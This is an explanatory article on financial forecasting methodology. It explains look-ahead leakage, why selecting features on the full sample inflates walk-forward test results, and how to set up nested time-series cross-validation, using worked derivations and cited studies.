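# Nested time-series cross-validation and feature selection in financial forecasting

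## Forecasts, held-out tests and look-ahead leakage

Financial forecasting uses present and past data to predict a future market outcome, such as next month's return on a stock index. Waiting years to see whether a new forecasting method works is impractical, so its builder fits it to one stretch of historical data and compares its forecasts with what happened in another. The comparison is fair only if the second stretch played no part in building the method. Nested time-series cross-validation is a way to meet this condition when the builder must also choose predictors and settings from many candidates. The builder runs a walk-forward test, which trains on the past, tests on the period that follows and then moves forward in time, and makes every choice using only the training data.

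### A running example

Suppose an analyst wants to forecast the monthly return of a stock index. She has 360 months of data, from January 1990 to December 2019, and 100 candidate predictors, including valuation measures such as the ratio of dividends to price, interest rates, inflation, and the recent returns of various trading strategies. That is a realistic number of predictors. *Anomalies and the Expected Market Return*, by Dong, Li and colleagues, forecasts the market return from the returns of 100 "anomalies", portfolios that buy stocks with some characteristic and sell stocks without it.

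The forecast origin is the moment the analyst makes a forecast, here the close of trading on the last day of a month. The horizon is the length of time after the origin that the forecast covers, here one month. The label is the outcome to predict, here the excess return, which is the index return over that month minus the return on cash. Features are the model's inputs, here the 100 predictors. The pipeline is every step from raw data to forecast: preparing the data, choosing features, tuning settings (such as how strongly to shrink the coefficients) and fitting the model.

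The information available at a forecast origin is whatever somebody could have known at that moment. US statisticians publish December's inflation figure in January, so a forecast made on 31 December can use November's figure but not December's, even though the analyst's spreadsheet shows it in the December row.

At short horizons, the time of day at which a forecast is made also matters. Chen (2026), in *A Statistical-Finance Benchmark for Same-Day Directional Stock Prediction*, forecast whether SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index, would close above its previous close. Chen made the forecasts just after the market opened, so the opening price was a legitimate feature, and a logistic regression (a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes) was right on 71.09% of the last 800 trading days. But the overnight part of the close-to-close move has already happened by the open. A trader who buys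 at the open cannot earn that part, and it may account for much of the 71% accuracy. Chen states the timing openly and makes no claim about trading profits, but a reader who missed the timing could easily take the accuracy as evidence of them.

### Training, validation and test data

The analyst might fit her model on the 240 months from 1990 to 2009, the training data, and score it on the 120 months from 2010 to 2019, the test data. If she also has to choose between versions of the model, she needs a third set, the validation data, to compare them. She could hold back 2005 to 2009 for this and use the test data only once, at the end. If she changes anything after seeing the test score, she has used the test data as validation data.

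This separation is needed because a model can overfit, meaning that it matches chance patterns in its training data that will not recur. Suppose that all 100 features in the running example are worthless and returns are pure noise. An ordinary regression on all of them over 240 months would still explain about 42% of the variation in the training returns on average (100 divided by 239), but its forecasts for 2010 to 2019 would be much worse than using no model.

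A single split wastes data and tests the model on only one stretch of history. Outside finance, the usual remedy is k-fold cross-validation. With k equal to five, the analyst cuts the 360 rows into five blocks of 72, trains on four and scores the fifth, repeats this until every block has been the test, and averages the five scores. This works well when the rows have no order. Here, scoring the first block would mean forecasting 1990 to 1995 with a model trained on 1996 to 2019, and shuffling the rows before cutting them would mix past and future in every block. Chen rejected ordinary k-fold for this reason. The alternative is to keep the time order and move the forecast origin. Documentation from the R Project, which maintains the statistical language R, calls this "rolling origin" evaluation and a single split "fixed origin" evaluation. The practical reason it gives for using a rolling origin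 is that an outlier or a sudden shift in a single test stretch can let a poor model beat a better one.

### Out-of-sample R², Sharpe ratio and t-statistic

Out-of-sample R² scores the forecasts themselves. Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, define it as

$$R^2_{OS} = 1 - \frac{\sum_t (r_t - \hat r_t)^2}{\sum_t (r_t - \bar r_t)^2}$$

where $r_t$ is the actual return in month $t$, $\hat r_t$ is the forecast from a model fitted on data through month $t-1$, and $\bar r_t$ is the average return through month $t-1$. If the model's squared errors over the test months sum to 0.495 and those of the past average sum to 0.500, the out-of-sample R² is 1%. The benchmark is the average of past returns, updated each month, because nobody at the origin could have known the average of the test period. A negative value means that the analyst would have done better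 to ignore her features. Campbell and Thompson pass on a point from the econometricians Todd Clark and Kenneth West: if returns are truly unpredictable, the expected value is a little below zero, since the model has to estimate an extra coefficient and the estimate adds error.

The Sharpe ratio scores a trading strategy built on the forecasts, for example one that holds the index when the forecast is positive and cash otherwise. It is, as O'Connor, in *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio*, defines it, the mean of the per-period returns in excess of cash divided by their standard deviation. With monthly mean $\hat\mu$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the annual figure is

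$$SR = \sqrt{12}\,\frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}$$

on the assumption that one month's return is independent of the next. Campbell and Thompson put the monthly Sharpe ratio of US stocks since 1871 at 0.108, which is 0.374 a year.

A high Sharpe ratio over a short record may be luck, and the t-statistic takes the length of the record into account. For $T$ months,

$$t = \frac{\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt{T}}$$

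which equals the annual Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years. An annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over twenty years gives a t-statistic of 3.35. Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, put the p-value in that case at 0.0008: a strategy with no true profit would show a t-statistic this far from zero, in either direction, eight times in ten thousand. The same Sharpe ratio over five years gives only 1.68, short of the customary threshold of about 2, which corresponds to a p-value of 5%. A feature in a regression has a t-statistic too, its estimated slope divided by the slope's standard error, and analysts often rank candidate features by it.

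The p-value is valid only for one strategy tested once. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio* (López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd) lists five common errors in interpreting the ratio, including ignoring repeated testing, statistical significance and the sample size that significance requires.

### Directional accuracy and the always-up rule

Many studies report a simpler score, the share of forecasts that got the direction right. Because stock prices rise more often than they fall, this score should be compared with that of an always-up rule, which forecasts a rise every time and uses no features, though people tend to compare it with the 50% expected from a coin flip. The always-up rule scored 52.57% on Chen's 800 trading days. Its score increases with the forecast horizon because the upward drift accumulates faster than the noise. If returns are independent and normally distributed, the monthly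 Sharpe ratio of 0.108 implies that stocks would beat cash in about 54% of months, 60% of half-years and 65% of years.

*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) describes a misleading result from Cheung's project to adapt TimesFM, Google's pretrained forecasting model, to stock prices. The project used LoRA, which saves compute by training small matrices added to the model and leaving its original weights fixed. An early version seemed to forecast direction with 77.8% accuracy, but on only about 45 test windows. The standard error is therefore about six percentage points, even if the windows are treated as independent.

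Cheung then recreated the conditions by training on 2014 to 2023, a rising market, and testing on 2024 to 2026 with stocks left out of training. At a horizon of 128 trading days, about six months, the always-up rule was right 70.4% of the time and the adapted model 62.6%. Cheung's headline measure, excess accuracy, is the model's accuracy minus that of the always-up rule on the same windows, so here it was about minus eight points. In a fuller test, with three successive test periods and two sets of stocks, excess accuracy was close to zero at shorter horizons. At 128 days, the model was right 64.1% of the time on S&P 500 stocks, compared with 65.8% for the rule, and 63.0% of the time on NASDAQ-100 stocks, compared with 71.0% for the rule.

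So market drift can account for nearly all of the 80%, and the small sample for the rest. The data do not show that the model is worse than the rule at six months, because the two disagreed in too few of the long windows for a test to separate them. Cheung claims no significance there. The stocks were also the current members of each index. Companies in an index today have mostly done well, so the always-up score is higher than an investor at the time would have seen. This affects the 70% as a general figure, but affects the comparison much less, since the model and the rule were tested on the same windows.

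### How much predictability there is

Monthly forecasts of stock returns, when tested out of sample, are only slightly better than the past average, if at all. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) reports that out-of-sample R² for stock returns is generally below 1%. Campbell and Thompson, who were defending predictability against the sceptics Amit Goyal and Ivo Welch, got monthly values between -0.66% and 0.32% from ordinary regressions on valuation ratios such as earnings to price. They raised these to between 0.24% and 0.97% by taking the coefficients from a simple valuation model instead of estimating them from the data.

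Later studies have also found weak evidence of predictability. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) retested 29 predictors from papers published after 2008, using data to the end of 2021. More than a third had lost their statistical significance even in-sample, and half of the others did poorly out of sample. A small number still performed reasonably well. Dong and colleagues had reported real predictive power using anomalies, but *Do Anomalies Really Predict Market Returns?* (Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues, 2024) challenged that approach. It applied machine-learning models to up to 153 anomaly portfolios in 42 countries, and the R² was typically negative. The predictability it found in single markets, including the United States, came from a handful of anomalies and depended on seemingly minor choices of method.

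Studies also disagree on which predictors work. In Campbell and Thompson's unrestricted monthly regressions, the earnings yield beat the past average and the dividend-price ratio did not, but in *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026), the dividend-price ratio is the only standard predictor that succeeds. Automatic methods for handling many features also perform poorly. *Benign Overfitting in Economic Forecasting via Noise Regularization* (2023) reports monthly R² from 1960 onward of -0.46% for the lasso, a regression that drops weak features, and -1.59% for ridge regression, which shrinks all coefficients. Its own method reached +0.37%.

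An R² this small can still be worth money. Campbell and Thompson show that R² should be judged against the market's squared Sharpe ratio, which is about 1.2% in monthly data. A predictor with an R² of 0.43%, their figure for a smoothed earnings yield, lets an investor who balances return against variance raise average portfolio return by a proportion of 0.43/1.2, or 36%, partly by taking more risk. By the same reasoning, they call regressions with a large R² "too profitable to believe", though larger values become credible at longer horizons.

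Effects this small make a biased test especially dangerous in finance. Optimism is the amount by which a reported test result exceeds what the same procedure would achieve on new data. Half a percentage point of optimism in R² would go unnoticed in most fields, but added to a true R² of 0.4%, it more than doubles the apparent signal. Chance alone can produce errors of about this size. A single feature with no predictive power, fitted over 240 months, has an in-sample R² of about 0.42% on average, as large as the real effect that Campbell and Thompson found.

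### Leakage, selection, and doing both at once

A test can go wrong when future information enters a forecast, a problem called look-ahead leakage. *Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (2026) defines look-ahead bias as the use of information not available at decision time. For example, an analyst who uses December's inflation figure on 31 December, before it is published, has introduced leakage even if she has only one feature and runs only one test. Reading the code may not reveal every case, because a large pretrained model's pretraining data can include future information even when the code supplies only contemporaneous inputs.

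A test can also go wrong with no leakage at all, because somebody tried many things and reported the best. Suppose the analyst runs 100 clean tests, one for each feature, in which every forecast uses only what was available at its origin, and then publishes the winner's score. Harvey (2015) illustrated the problem with 200 random return series whose true mean was zero: one of them showed a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a t-statistic of 2.91. If $N$ independent tries all lack real value, Harvey and Liu give the chance that at least one reaches a p-value of $p$ as

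$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

At a 5% significance threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% for ten tries and over 99% for the analyst's 100 features. By the same formula, the best of those 100 features has a 50% chance of a t-statistic above 2.7.

Searching among candidate strategies is legitimate as long as the search doesn't use the test data. Nikolopoulos (2026), in *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning*, proves that when returns are unpredictable, the best in-sample t-statistic keeps growing with the number of distinct strategies tried, while the chosen strategy's t-statistic on later, untouched data does not. Nikolopoulos also describes how leakage compounds this problem, since it makes some candidates look better than they are and a search for the best candidate then tends to pick those.

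Selecting features on the full sample causes both look-ahead leakage and selection bias. Suppose an analyst has 100 candidate features and monthly data from 1990 to 2019. She computes each feature's t-statistic over all 360 months, keeps the five largest, and only then splits the data, fitting the model on 1990 to 2009 and testing it on 2010 to 2019. The model is fitted only on training data, and every feature value was public at its forecast origin. But the choice of features depends on returns up to December 2019, so nobody could have made it in December 2009. The five features were also chosen partly because they happened to match returns in the test period, which tends to inflate the test score. Keeping all 100 features would have avoided both problems. If she had ranked them on 1990 to 2009 alone, the selected features would still have looked too good in those years, but their luck would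 not have carried over into the test.

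## Why choosing features on the full sample inflates the test result

A short calculation gives the amount by which full-sample selection inflates the test result. The effect is clearest when every feature is worthless, because no forecast then has any real predictive value and the whole test result is upward bias.

### How luck reaches the test period

Take a shorter record than before, the 240 months from January 2000 to December 2019. The analyst trains on the first ten years and tests on the last ten. She has 100 features, all pure noise, independent of each other and of returns. To keep the formulas short, scale every feature and the return to mean zero and variance one, so that covariance and correlation are the same thing. Over the full sample, the correlation between a feature $x$ and the return $r$ is the average of the monthly products:

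$$c_{\text{full}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t r_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the feature at the forecast origin, $r_t$ is the return over the following month, and $T$ is 240. The sum has a training part and a test part:

$$T\,c_{\text{full}} = T_{\text{train}}\,c_{\text{train}} + T_{\text{test}}\,c_{\text{test}}$$

For a noise feature, $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{test}}$ are independent and both average zero, which is why an untouched test period works.

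Now suppose that the analyst knows $c_{\text{full}}$. The 240 products are interchangeable, since nothing about a noise feature distinguishes March 2004 from March 2014. Given the total, each month therefore has the same expected product, namely the full-sample average. That applies to the test months too:

$$E\left[c_{\text{test}} \mid c_{\text{full}}\right] = c_{\text{full}}$$

If a feature has a full-sample correlation of 0.18, its 240 products add up to about 43, and the best guess is that each decade contributed half of that. A high total therefore makes a high sum likely in both decades.

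The analyst selects features using only their full-sample correlations, or t-statistics, which rank the features in the same order. How each total divides between the two decades doesn't affect which features are selected, so the equation holds for the selected features as it does for any other. Because these features have the largest $c_{\text{full}}$, their correlations in the test period are, on average, equally large. Given $c_{\text{full}}$, the standard deviation of $c_{\text{test}}$ around that average is $\sqrt{1/T_{\text{test}} - 1/T}$, or about 0.065 here.

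This calculation does not depend on the order of the months. It holds for any 120 months that the analyst sets aside, so splitting the data chronologically does not help. Purging, which drops training rows whose labels overlap the test period, does not help either, because the test labels have already influenced the choice of features. The test correlation would still average $c_{\text{full}}$ if the analyst left a gap of several years between the training and test periods, or fit no model and bet on the winning feature.

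Real predictors such as the dividend-price ratio move slowly, so their monthly observations are not interchangeable. If returns are unpredictable, a slightly different version of the argument still holds, in which the expected slope of returns on the feature in the test period equals the full-sample slope.

The equation also holds for features with some real predictive power, provided the relationship is stable over time. Suppose a feature's true correlation with returns is 0.05 and its full-sample correlation is 0.18. Its expected test correlation is also 0.18, and 0.13 of that is optimism. The test result is then a noisier copy of the full-sample result and adds no evidence about how much of that result was luck.

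### The best noise feature, and the ten best

Over 240 months, the t-statistic of a noise feature is close to a standard normal variable. The largest absolute value among 100 independent noise features averages about 2.75. Dividing by $\sqrt{240}$ gives a full-sample correlation of about 0.18. By the equation above, this is also the average correlation in the test decade.

To turn the correlation into a Sharpe ratio, suppose that the analyst holds the index in proportion to the feature, long when the forecast is positive and short when it is negative. If features and returns are normally distributed, the strategy's monthly return has mean $\rho$ and variance $1+\rho^2$, in units where the index has variance one. The annual Sharpe ratio is then

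$$SR = \sqrt{12}\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

which comes to about 0.6 for a correlation of 0.18. The true value is zero, and simply holding US stocks has earned about 0.37.

The out-of-sample R² is just as misleading. If the analyst fits a regression on the feature she chose on the full sample, using data from 2000 to 2009, and forecasts 2010 to 2019, the R² averages about 2%, more than twice what genuine monthly predictors usually reach. If she had chosen the best feature on 2000 to 2009 alone, its training correlation would have been even higher, about 0.25, because chance correlations are larger in shorter samples. But its test correlation would have averaged zero and its R² between -6% and -7%.

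Most analysts keep more than one feature. The ten best of the 100 have an average absolute t-statistic of about 2.04, which corresponds to a correlation with returns of 0.132. Suppose the analyst reverses the sign of any that correlate negatively with returns, then adds the ten with equal weights. The part of the sum that correlates with returns grows with the number of features, while the noise grows only with its square root, so the sum's correlation with returns is about $0.132 \times \sqrt{10}$, or 0.42, and the Sharpe ratio is about 1.3. These figures are slightly too high because all ten features correlate by chance with the same returns, and therefore correlate slightly with each other. Allowing for that lowers the correlation to about 0.39 and the Sharpe ratio to about 1.25.

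Over a ten-year test, a Sharpe ratio of 1.25 has a t-statistic of about 4. So ten noise features selected on the full sample would usually pass any standard significance threshold, even when tested on a decade that the model was not fitted to. Taking the features' signs from the training decade alone makes little difference, because a feature whose chance correlation over twenty years was strong enough for it to be selected nearly always had the same sign in the first ten. The test correlation of the average selected feature falls by only about a tenth.

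### What makes the bias larger or smaller

The same calculation gives the average Sharpe ratio in the test period for other numbers of months, candidates and kept features. In every row of the table below, the features are independent noise, the analyst selects them and chooses their signs on the full sample, and the true Sharpe ratio is zero. Values are rounded to the nearest 0.05.

| Months in full sample | Candidates | Kept | Average test Sharpe ratio |
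|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 10 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 240 | 100 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 240 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 240 | 100 | 5 | 1.05 |
| 240 | 100 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 240 | 100 | 50 | 1.55 |
| 240 | 100 | 100 | 1.45 |
| 120 | 100 | 10 | 1.60 |
| 480 | 100 | 10 | 0.95 |

Increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 1,000 raises the best absolute t-statistic only from about 1.9 to 3.4, because large values of a normal variable are rare. The number of features kept matters more, since each extra lucky feature diversifies away some of the noise in the others. That gain stops at about half of the candidates, because the remaining features' chance correlations with the target are too weak to make them worth adding.

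A longer record helps slowly, because a lucky correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of months. The analyst needs four times as much data to halve it. Switching to daily data gives her 21 times as many rows and makes the lucky daily correlation smaller, but it does not reduce the inflation in the annual Sharpe ratio. That depends on the best t-statistic divided by the square root of the number of years, which stays the same.

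Correlation among the candidates reduces the bias. If the 100 candidates are really ten groups of ten near-copies, the analyst is choosing from about ten independent features, and the best has an average Sharpe ratio of 0.40 instead of 0.60. If she keeps the ten best, she mostly gets copies of the same feature, and the Sharpe ratio stays near 0.40, whereas independent features would have given 1.25. Real candidate lists fall between these extremes. Dividend-price and earnings-price ratios share a denominator and tend to move together, while inflation and the returns of a trading strategy have much less in common. The table is therefore closer to a worst case for a given number of columns.

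### Random signals on real stock returns

Real returns are not normally distributed and their volatility changes over time, so the calculation is worth checking on market data. Novy-Marx (2016), in *Testing strategies based on multiple signals*, did this with random signals, which could not predict returns. The data were US stock returns from January 1995 to December 2014, taken from CRSP, the standard academic database of US stock prices. At the start of each year, Novy-Marx drew a random number for every stock and built a portfolio that weighted the stocks in proportion to their numbers. Novy-Marx then measured the portfolio's return in excess of the average stock.

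Novy-Marx then imitated a researcher who tries $n$ such signals, reverses those with negative past performance, keeps the $k$ strongest, and combines them into one strategy. Novy-Marx repeated this 100,000 times for each pair of $k$ and $n$ and found the 5% critical value, the t-statistic that only 5% of these worthless strategies exceed. That value is 1.96 for one strategy tested once. It was almost 3.5 for the best 2 signals of 10, above 4 for the best 3 of 20, and 5 for the best 4 of 40.

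Only an unusually lucky strategy passes these thresholds, but the typical one also does well. For the best 3 of 20 features, the t-statistics were centred on about 3.15, with a standard deviation of 0.56. Over twenty years, a t-statistic of 3.15 corresponds to an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.70, even though the data were random numbers.

Novy-Marx held back no test period, so the t-statistics come from the same twenty years used for selection. The derivation above implies that if a researcher selects on all twenty years and then "tests" on the last ten, the Sharpe ratio in those ten years still averages about 0.70, with a t-statistic of about 2.2, which many readers would accept as confirmation.

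The theoretical version of the experiment assumes, like the table above, that the signals' returns are normal and uncorrelated. Its critical values were close to those from the real data but slightly lower, a difference Novy-Marx attributes to the fat tails and changing volatility of real returns. This close match supports using the simple calculation as a guide for nearly independent signals, like the experiment's random numbers, which were drawn separately for every stock. The experiment does not cover families of overlapping signals.

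Novy-Marx also gives a rule of thumb that choosing the best $k$ of $n$ signals is nearly as biased as choosing the single best of $n^k$. By this rule, choosing the best 2 of 10 is like choosing the best 1 of 100, while Novy-Marx's exact equivalent is the best 1 of 73. The rule becomes less accurate as $k$ grows. For the best 3 of 20 it gives 8,000 and the exact equivalent is 1,780, and for the best 5 of 40 it gives about 102 million and the exact equivalent is 483,000. These gaps matter less than they seem to because critical values rise slowly with the number of candidates. The single best of 1,780 signals needs a t-statistic of about 4.2, and the single best of 8,000 needs about 4.5. For the best 5 of 40, the exact equivalent gives 5.3 and the rule gives 6.2, so the approximation is no longer close. A better approximation, which is also a step in Novy-Marx's argument, is the number of ways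 to choose $k$ signals from $n$, which is 658,008 for 5 of 40.

### Choosing the direction of a signal

A researcher who uses every signal she considered is still selecting on past performance if she used it to choose each signal's direction. If a strategy based on a random signal returned a little less than the average stock, the reversed strategy returned a little more. Picking the better of the two guarantees that every signal contributes a positive past return relative to the average stock.

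The average absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, about 0.8. If the researcher signs $k$ worthless signals this way and weights them equally, Novy-Marx shows that the expected t-statistic of the combination is about

$$0.8\sqrt{k}$$

The expected value is 2.5 with ten signals and 4 with 25. Ten signals can point up or down in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations, and signing each by its own past performance picks the combination with the best record. If the researcher also starts with $2k$ signals and keeps the strongest $k$, the expected value rises by almost 60%, to $1.27\sqrt{k}$.

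Keeping all the signals can inflate the test result more than picking the best one, and weighting them by past performance inflates it further. By Novy-Marx's formulas, the 5% critical value is about 2.8 for a researcher who reports only the best of ten signals, about 3.5 for one who keeps all ten and signs them, and about 4.3 for one who also gives the stronger signals more weight.

The same thing happens in the running example. Keeping all 100 features gives a test Sharpe ratio of 1.45, even though the analyst took only their signs from the full sample. If she had taken the signs from the training decade, the average test Sharpe ratio would have been zero. Using economic theory to fix the signs would also remove the bias, as long as the researcher settled on the theory before anyone looked at the data.

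Novy-Marx still sees value in combining signals, since those that work individually work better together. He advises testing each signal separately, with a stricter threshold that reflects at least the number of signals in use, and not trusting a group of signals just because they performed well together in the past.

### Random labels and gene data

Researchers in genetics ran into full-sample selection earlier and in a more extreme form, because they have thousands of features and only dozens of rows. Around 2000, several studies reported that the activity of two or three genes was enough to classify tumour samples almost without error. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, showed that much of this accuracy arose because the studies had chosen the genes using all the samples before splitting them to measure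 the error.

Ambroise and McLachlan reanalysed two well-known data sets, one with 62 colon samples and 2,000 genes and the other with 72 leukaemia samples and 7,129 genes. With three genes chosen on all the samples, the cross-validated error was 6.5% for colon and zero for leukaemia. When they repeated the gene selection inside each training fold, the error was around 15% and 5%. The genes were still informative, but less so than they had appeared when chosen on all the samples.

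They then shuffled the labels of the colon samples at random, twenty times, so that no gene had any real relation to the labels, and ran the same selection procedure. With selection outside the cross-validation, the error was still close to zero when they kept 128 genes. With selection inside, it was between 40% and 45%, about what guessing would achieve. A shuffled-label test shows the bias clearly because the right answer is known in advance.

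The standard textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman (2009) illustrates the problem with 50 samples in two classes and 5,000 predictors unrelated to the classes. Using all 50 samples to choose the 100 predictors most correlated with the classes, and cross-validating only afterwards, gives an average error of 3%, although the true error is 50%. *A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques* (2006) called this bias well known but still listed a fairly large number of studies that had it.

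*Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives a more recent version, with 60 observations, random labels split evenly between two classes, and 10,000 noise features. Ranking the features on all 60 observations and cross-validating only the classifier gives an accuracy of 93.3%, while repeating the ranking and tuning inside nested cross-validation gives 51.7%. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer set these figures by hand as a teaching example rather than simulating them, so on their own they illustrate the problem but are not evidence for it.

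The derivation suggests that the 93.3% is realistic, though. With 60 observations, the ten best of 10,000 noise features each have a correlation of about 0.45 with the labels, and an equally weighted sum of them would classify about 94% of the observations correctly. The analyst's 100 features and 240 months inflate the result much less, but a smaller inflation is enough to mislead her. Nobody would believe a 93% accuracy in forecasting next month's market direction, whereas a Sharpe ratio of 1.25 looks like a good strategy.

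### Steps that use labels and steps that do not

Selecting features by their full-sample correlation with returns uses the test period's labels. Other steps, such as keeping the features with the highest variance, use the test period's feature values but not its labels. The bias in the derivation came from choosing features that happened to correlate with test-period returns, and a rule that doesn't use returns cannot favour those features. If the features are noise, the ones a variance filter keeps still have an average correlation of zero with test returns.

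In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) compared choosing features by t-statistic, which uses the diagnoses, with choosing them by variance, which does not. They used real data with 22,277 gene measurements from 59 people, 40 with Parkinson's disease and 19 without. They scored the model by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A regularised logistic regression scored 0.998 when they chose 50 measurements by t-statistic on all 59 people, but 0.711 when they made the same choice inside each training fold. Choosing 50 measurements by variance caused no inflation, as the model scored 0.502 when they chose on everyone and 0.518 when they chose inside the folds.

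The variance comparison is weaker than it looks because the model did no better than chance in both cases, and a model with no predictive power is a poor way to detect a small leak. The comparison with labels does not have this problem, and its gap of 0.287 was statistically significant even with so few people.

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, tested more kinds of preprocessing step on six public data sets and two synthetic ones, using the same random splits for the clean and leaky versions of each step. Sharma added between 150 and 300 columns of noise to each data set so that some would look useful by chance. Choosing features by their relation to the labels before splitting the data raised the score by 1.93 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Filling in missing values with full-sample medians, or scaling with full-sample averages, did not raise the score and changed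 it by about a tenth of a point or less.

Another of Sharma's experiments varied how much each test label could influence the features. It used target encoding, which replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average label of the rows in that category. The categories were random, so they had no predictive value. Computing the averages before splitting inflated the score by 5.87 points with about two rows per category and by 0.61 points with fifty. Each row's own label makes up about half of its feature in a category of two rows and about a fiftieth in a category of fifty, so the leak grew with the weight of the test label, as expected from the explanation above.

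A much larger survey, *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), ran clean and leaky versions of the same procedures on 2,047 data sets. Fitting preparation steps such as scaling on all the data changed the score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by at most 0.005. Choosing among model configurations by their test result added about 0.040. Using the labels to select features before splitting the data made almost no difference on typical data sets (median about 1,900 rows and 18 features), but it added 0.018 on average on the 49 data sets with more than one feature for every ten rows.

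Roth finds near-zero bias in typical data sets, but the analyst has 100 features and 240 months, or about four features for every ten rows, which is well inside the range where the bias appeared. Roth also finds that the part of the inflation due to noise shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, the same rate as in the derivation. An average score that is 0.018 too high matters little when the true signal is strong, but in forecasting returns, an error of that size could exceed the whole signal. Sharma's random splits and most of Roth's data sets have no time order, so both studies are evidence about the mechanism but not about the size of the bias in market forecasts.

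Selecting features without using the labels can still bias the test result. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman made an exception to their warning for filtering features by variance before splitting, because the filter does not use the labels. Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, showed that this is not safe in general. In their simulations, they kept the features with the highest variance across all rows and then ran a linear regression. The error was larger on the held-out rows than on new data, so the test was too pessimistic. The filter tended to select features with extreme values in the held-out rows, which produced large errors there.

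In Moscovich and Rosset's other examples the bias could go either way, and in one it changed sign as they raised the noise in the data. Of 20 papers published in *Science* over a year and a half that used cross-validation, seven had first applied some label-free step to the whole data set. The textbook is right that a label-free filter gives noise features no advantage, which matters most when testing whether any signal exists. But when there is real signal, the filter can still distort the estimated error. Fitting every step on the training data alone prevents both this distortion and any advantage for noise features, with little downside.

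A data preparation step that doesn't use labels can still become label-based if an analyst selects it by performance. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that people often try several ways of preparing their data, such as different treatments of missing values, and keep whichever performs best. This is tuning, even if they don't call it that. If the analyst compares the treatments by test score, her choice depends on the test labels, even though the treatments themselves don't use them.

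In market data, unlike gene data, this month's return is the label of one row and, for any model that uses past returns, a feature of the next. An analyst who filters or ranks past-return columns over the full sample therefore uses test-period labels, even if she never looks at the label column.

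## Setting up the outer walk-forward test

The outer loop is the walk-forward part of nested cross-validation that measures performance. Its training data must end before the test begins, because otherwise running every step on the training data alone doesn't protect the test. The test must also be long enough to give an informative result. In a simulation by Nikolopoulos, the best of 1,000 worthless strategies typically had a test statistic about five times as large on the data used to pick it as on later data, which gives an idea of how much luck a separate test period removes.

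Suppose the analyst's data now run to December 2025, giving her 432 months, and she forecasts the index's excess return over the next three months instead of one. Each month-end is a row, with the features known at that close and the following three months' return as the label. She makes her first test forecast at the end of December 2004 and tests on 21 yearly blocks.

### The first training window

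A short first training window leaves more years for testing, while a long one gives the early models more training data. The table shows this trade-off for four starting dates. The standard error is the typical amount by which the measured annual Sharpe ratio varies by chance.

| First forecast, end of | Rows to train the first model | Test years | Standard error of Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
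| December 1999 | 117 | 26 | 0.20 |
| December 2004 | 177 | 21 | 0.22 |
| December 2009 | 237 | 16 | 0.25 |
| December 2014 | 297 | 11 | 0.30 |

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, proves that no design that trains only on the past can avoid this exchange. Let $\alpha$ be the smallest training set, as a share of all rows, and $\beta$ the share of rows that the test covers. Then

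$$\alpha + \beta \le 1$$

because the model that forecasts the earliest test row cannot train on that row or on anything after it. In the analyst's design, 177 of the 432 rows train the first model ($\alpha = 0.41$) and 250 rows receive a score ($\beta = 0.58$). She loses two of the other five in the gap between training and test. The last three, at the end of 2025, have labels that run into 2026.

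The content of the first training window matters as well as its length. A window from 1990 to 1999 covers mostly a long rally, so a model trained on it may learn simply to buy. Starting the test at the end of 2004 puts the crash of 2000 to 2002 in the first training window. López de Prado (2017), in *The 10 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail*, describes a test that starts in January 2007. After the mix of rallies and sell-offs up to March 2009, the strategy favors neither buying nor selling, but it learns to buy during the long rally that follows. Running the test on the same years in reverse order would give a very different result.

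A walk-forward test also tends to understate how well the final model will do. The 21 models train on 297 rows on average, but the model the analyst would use at the end of 2025 can train on 429. Li shows that this bias favours simple models, since complex ones gain more from extra data. In a linear regression, estimating each extra coefficient lowers out-of-sample R² by about $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of training rows. Averaged over the 21 models, that is 0.36 percentage points per feature, compared with 0.23 for the final model. With five features, the test would understate R² by more than half a percentage point, which is about the size of a real monthly signal.

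### Expanding or rolling windows

An expanding window keeps every row since January 1990, so the last of the 21 models trains on 417 rows. A rolling window keeps a fixed number, say the latest 177, and drops the oldest year whenever it adds a new one. Rolling windows suit a market whose behaviour changes, because old data may mislead the model. *LSTM-ARIMA as a Hybrid Approach in Algorithmic Investment Strategies* (2024) uses rolling windows in the belief that they are more robust, with 1,000 trading days for training, 250 for validation and the next 250 for testing.

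Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, derives an approximation that combines the two effects, for a model that forecasts a series from its own last value. For a single weak feature it reduces to

$$R^2 \approx \varphi_{\text{test}}^2 - (\varphi_{\text{test}} - \varphi_{\text{train}})^2 - \frac{1}{n}$$

where $\varphi_{\text{test}}$ is the feature's correlation with the label in the test period and $\varphi_{\text{train}}$ is its correlation in the middle of the training window. The second term is the cost of drift, meaning gradual change in the relationship, and the third is the cost of estimating from few rows.

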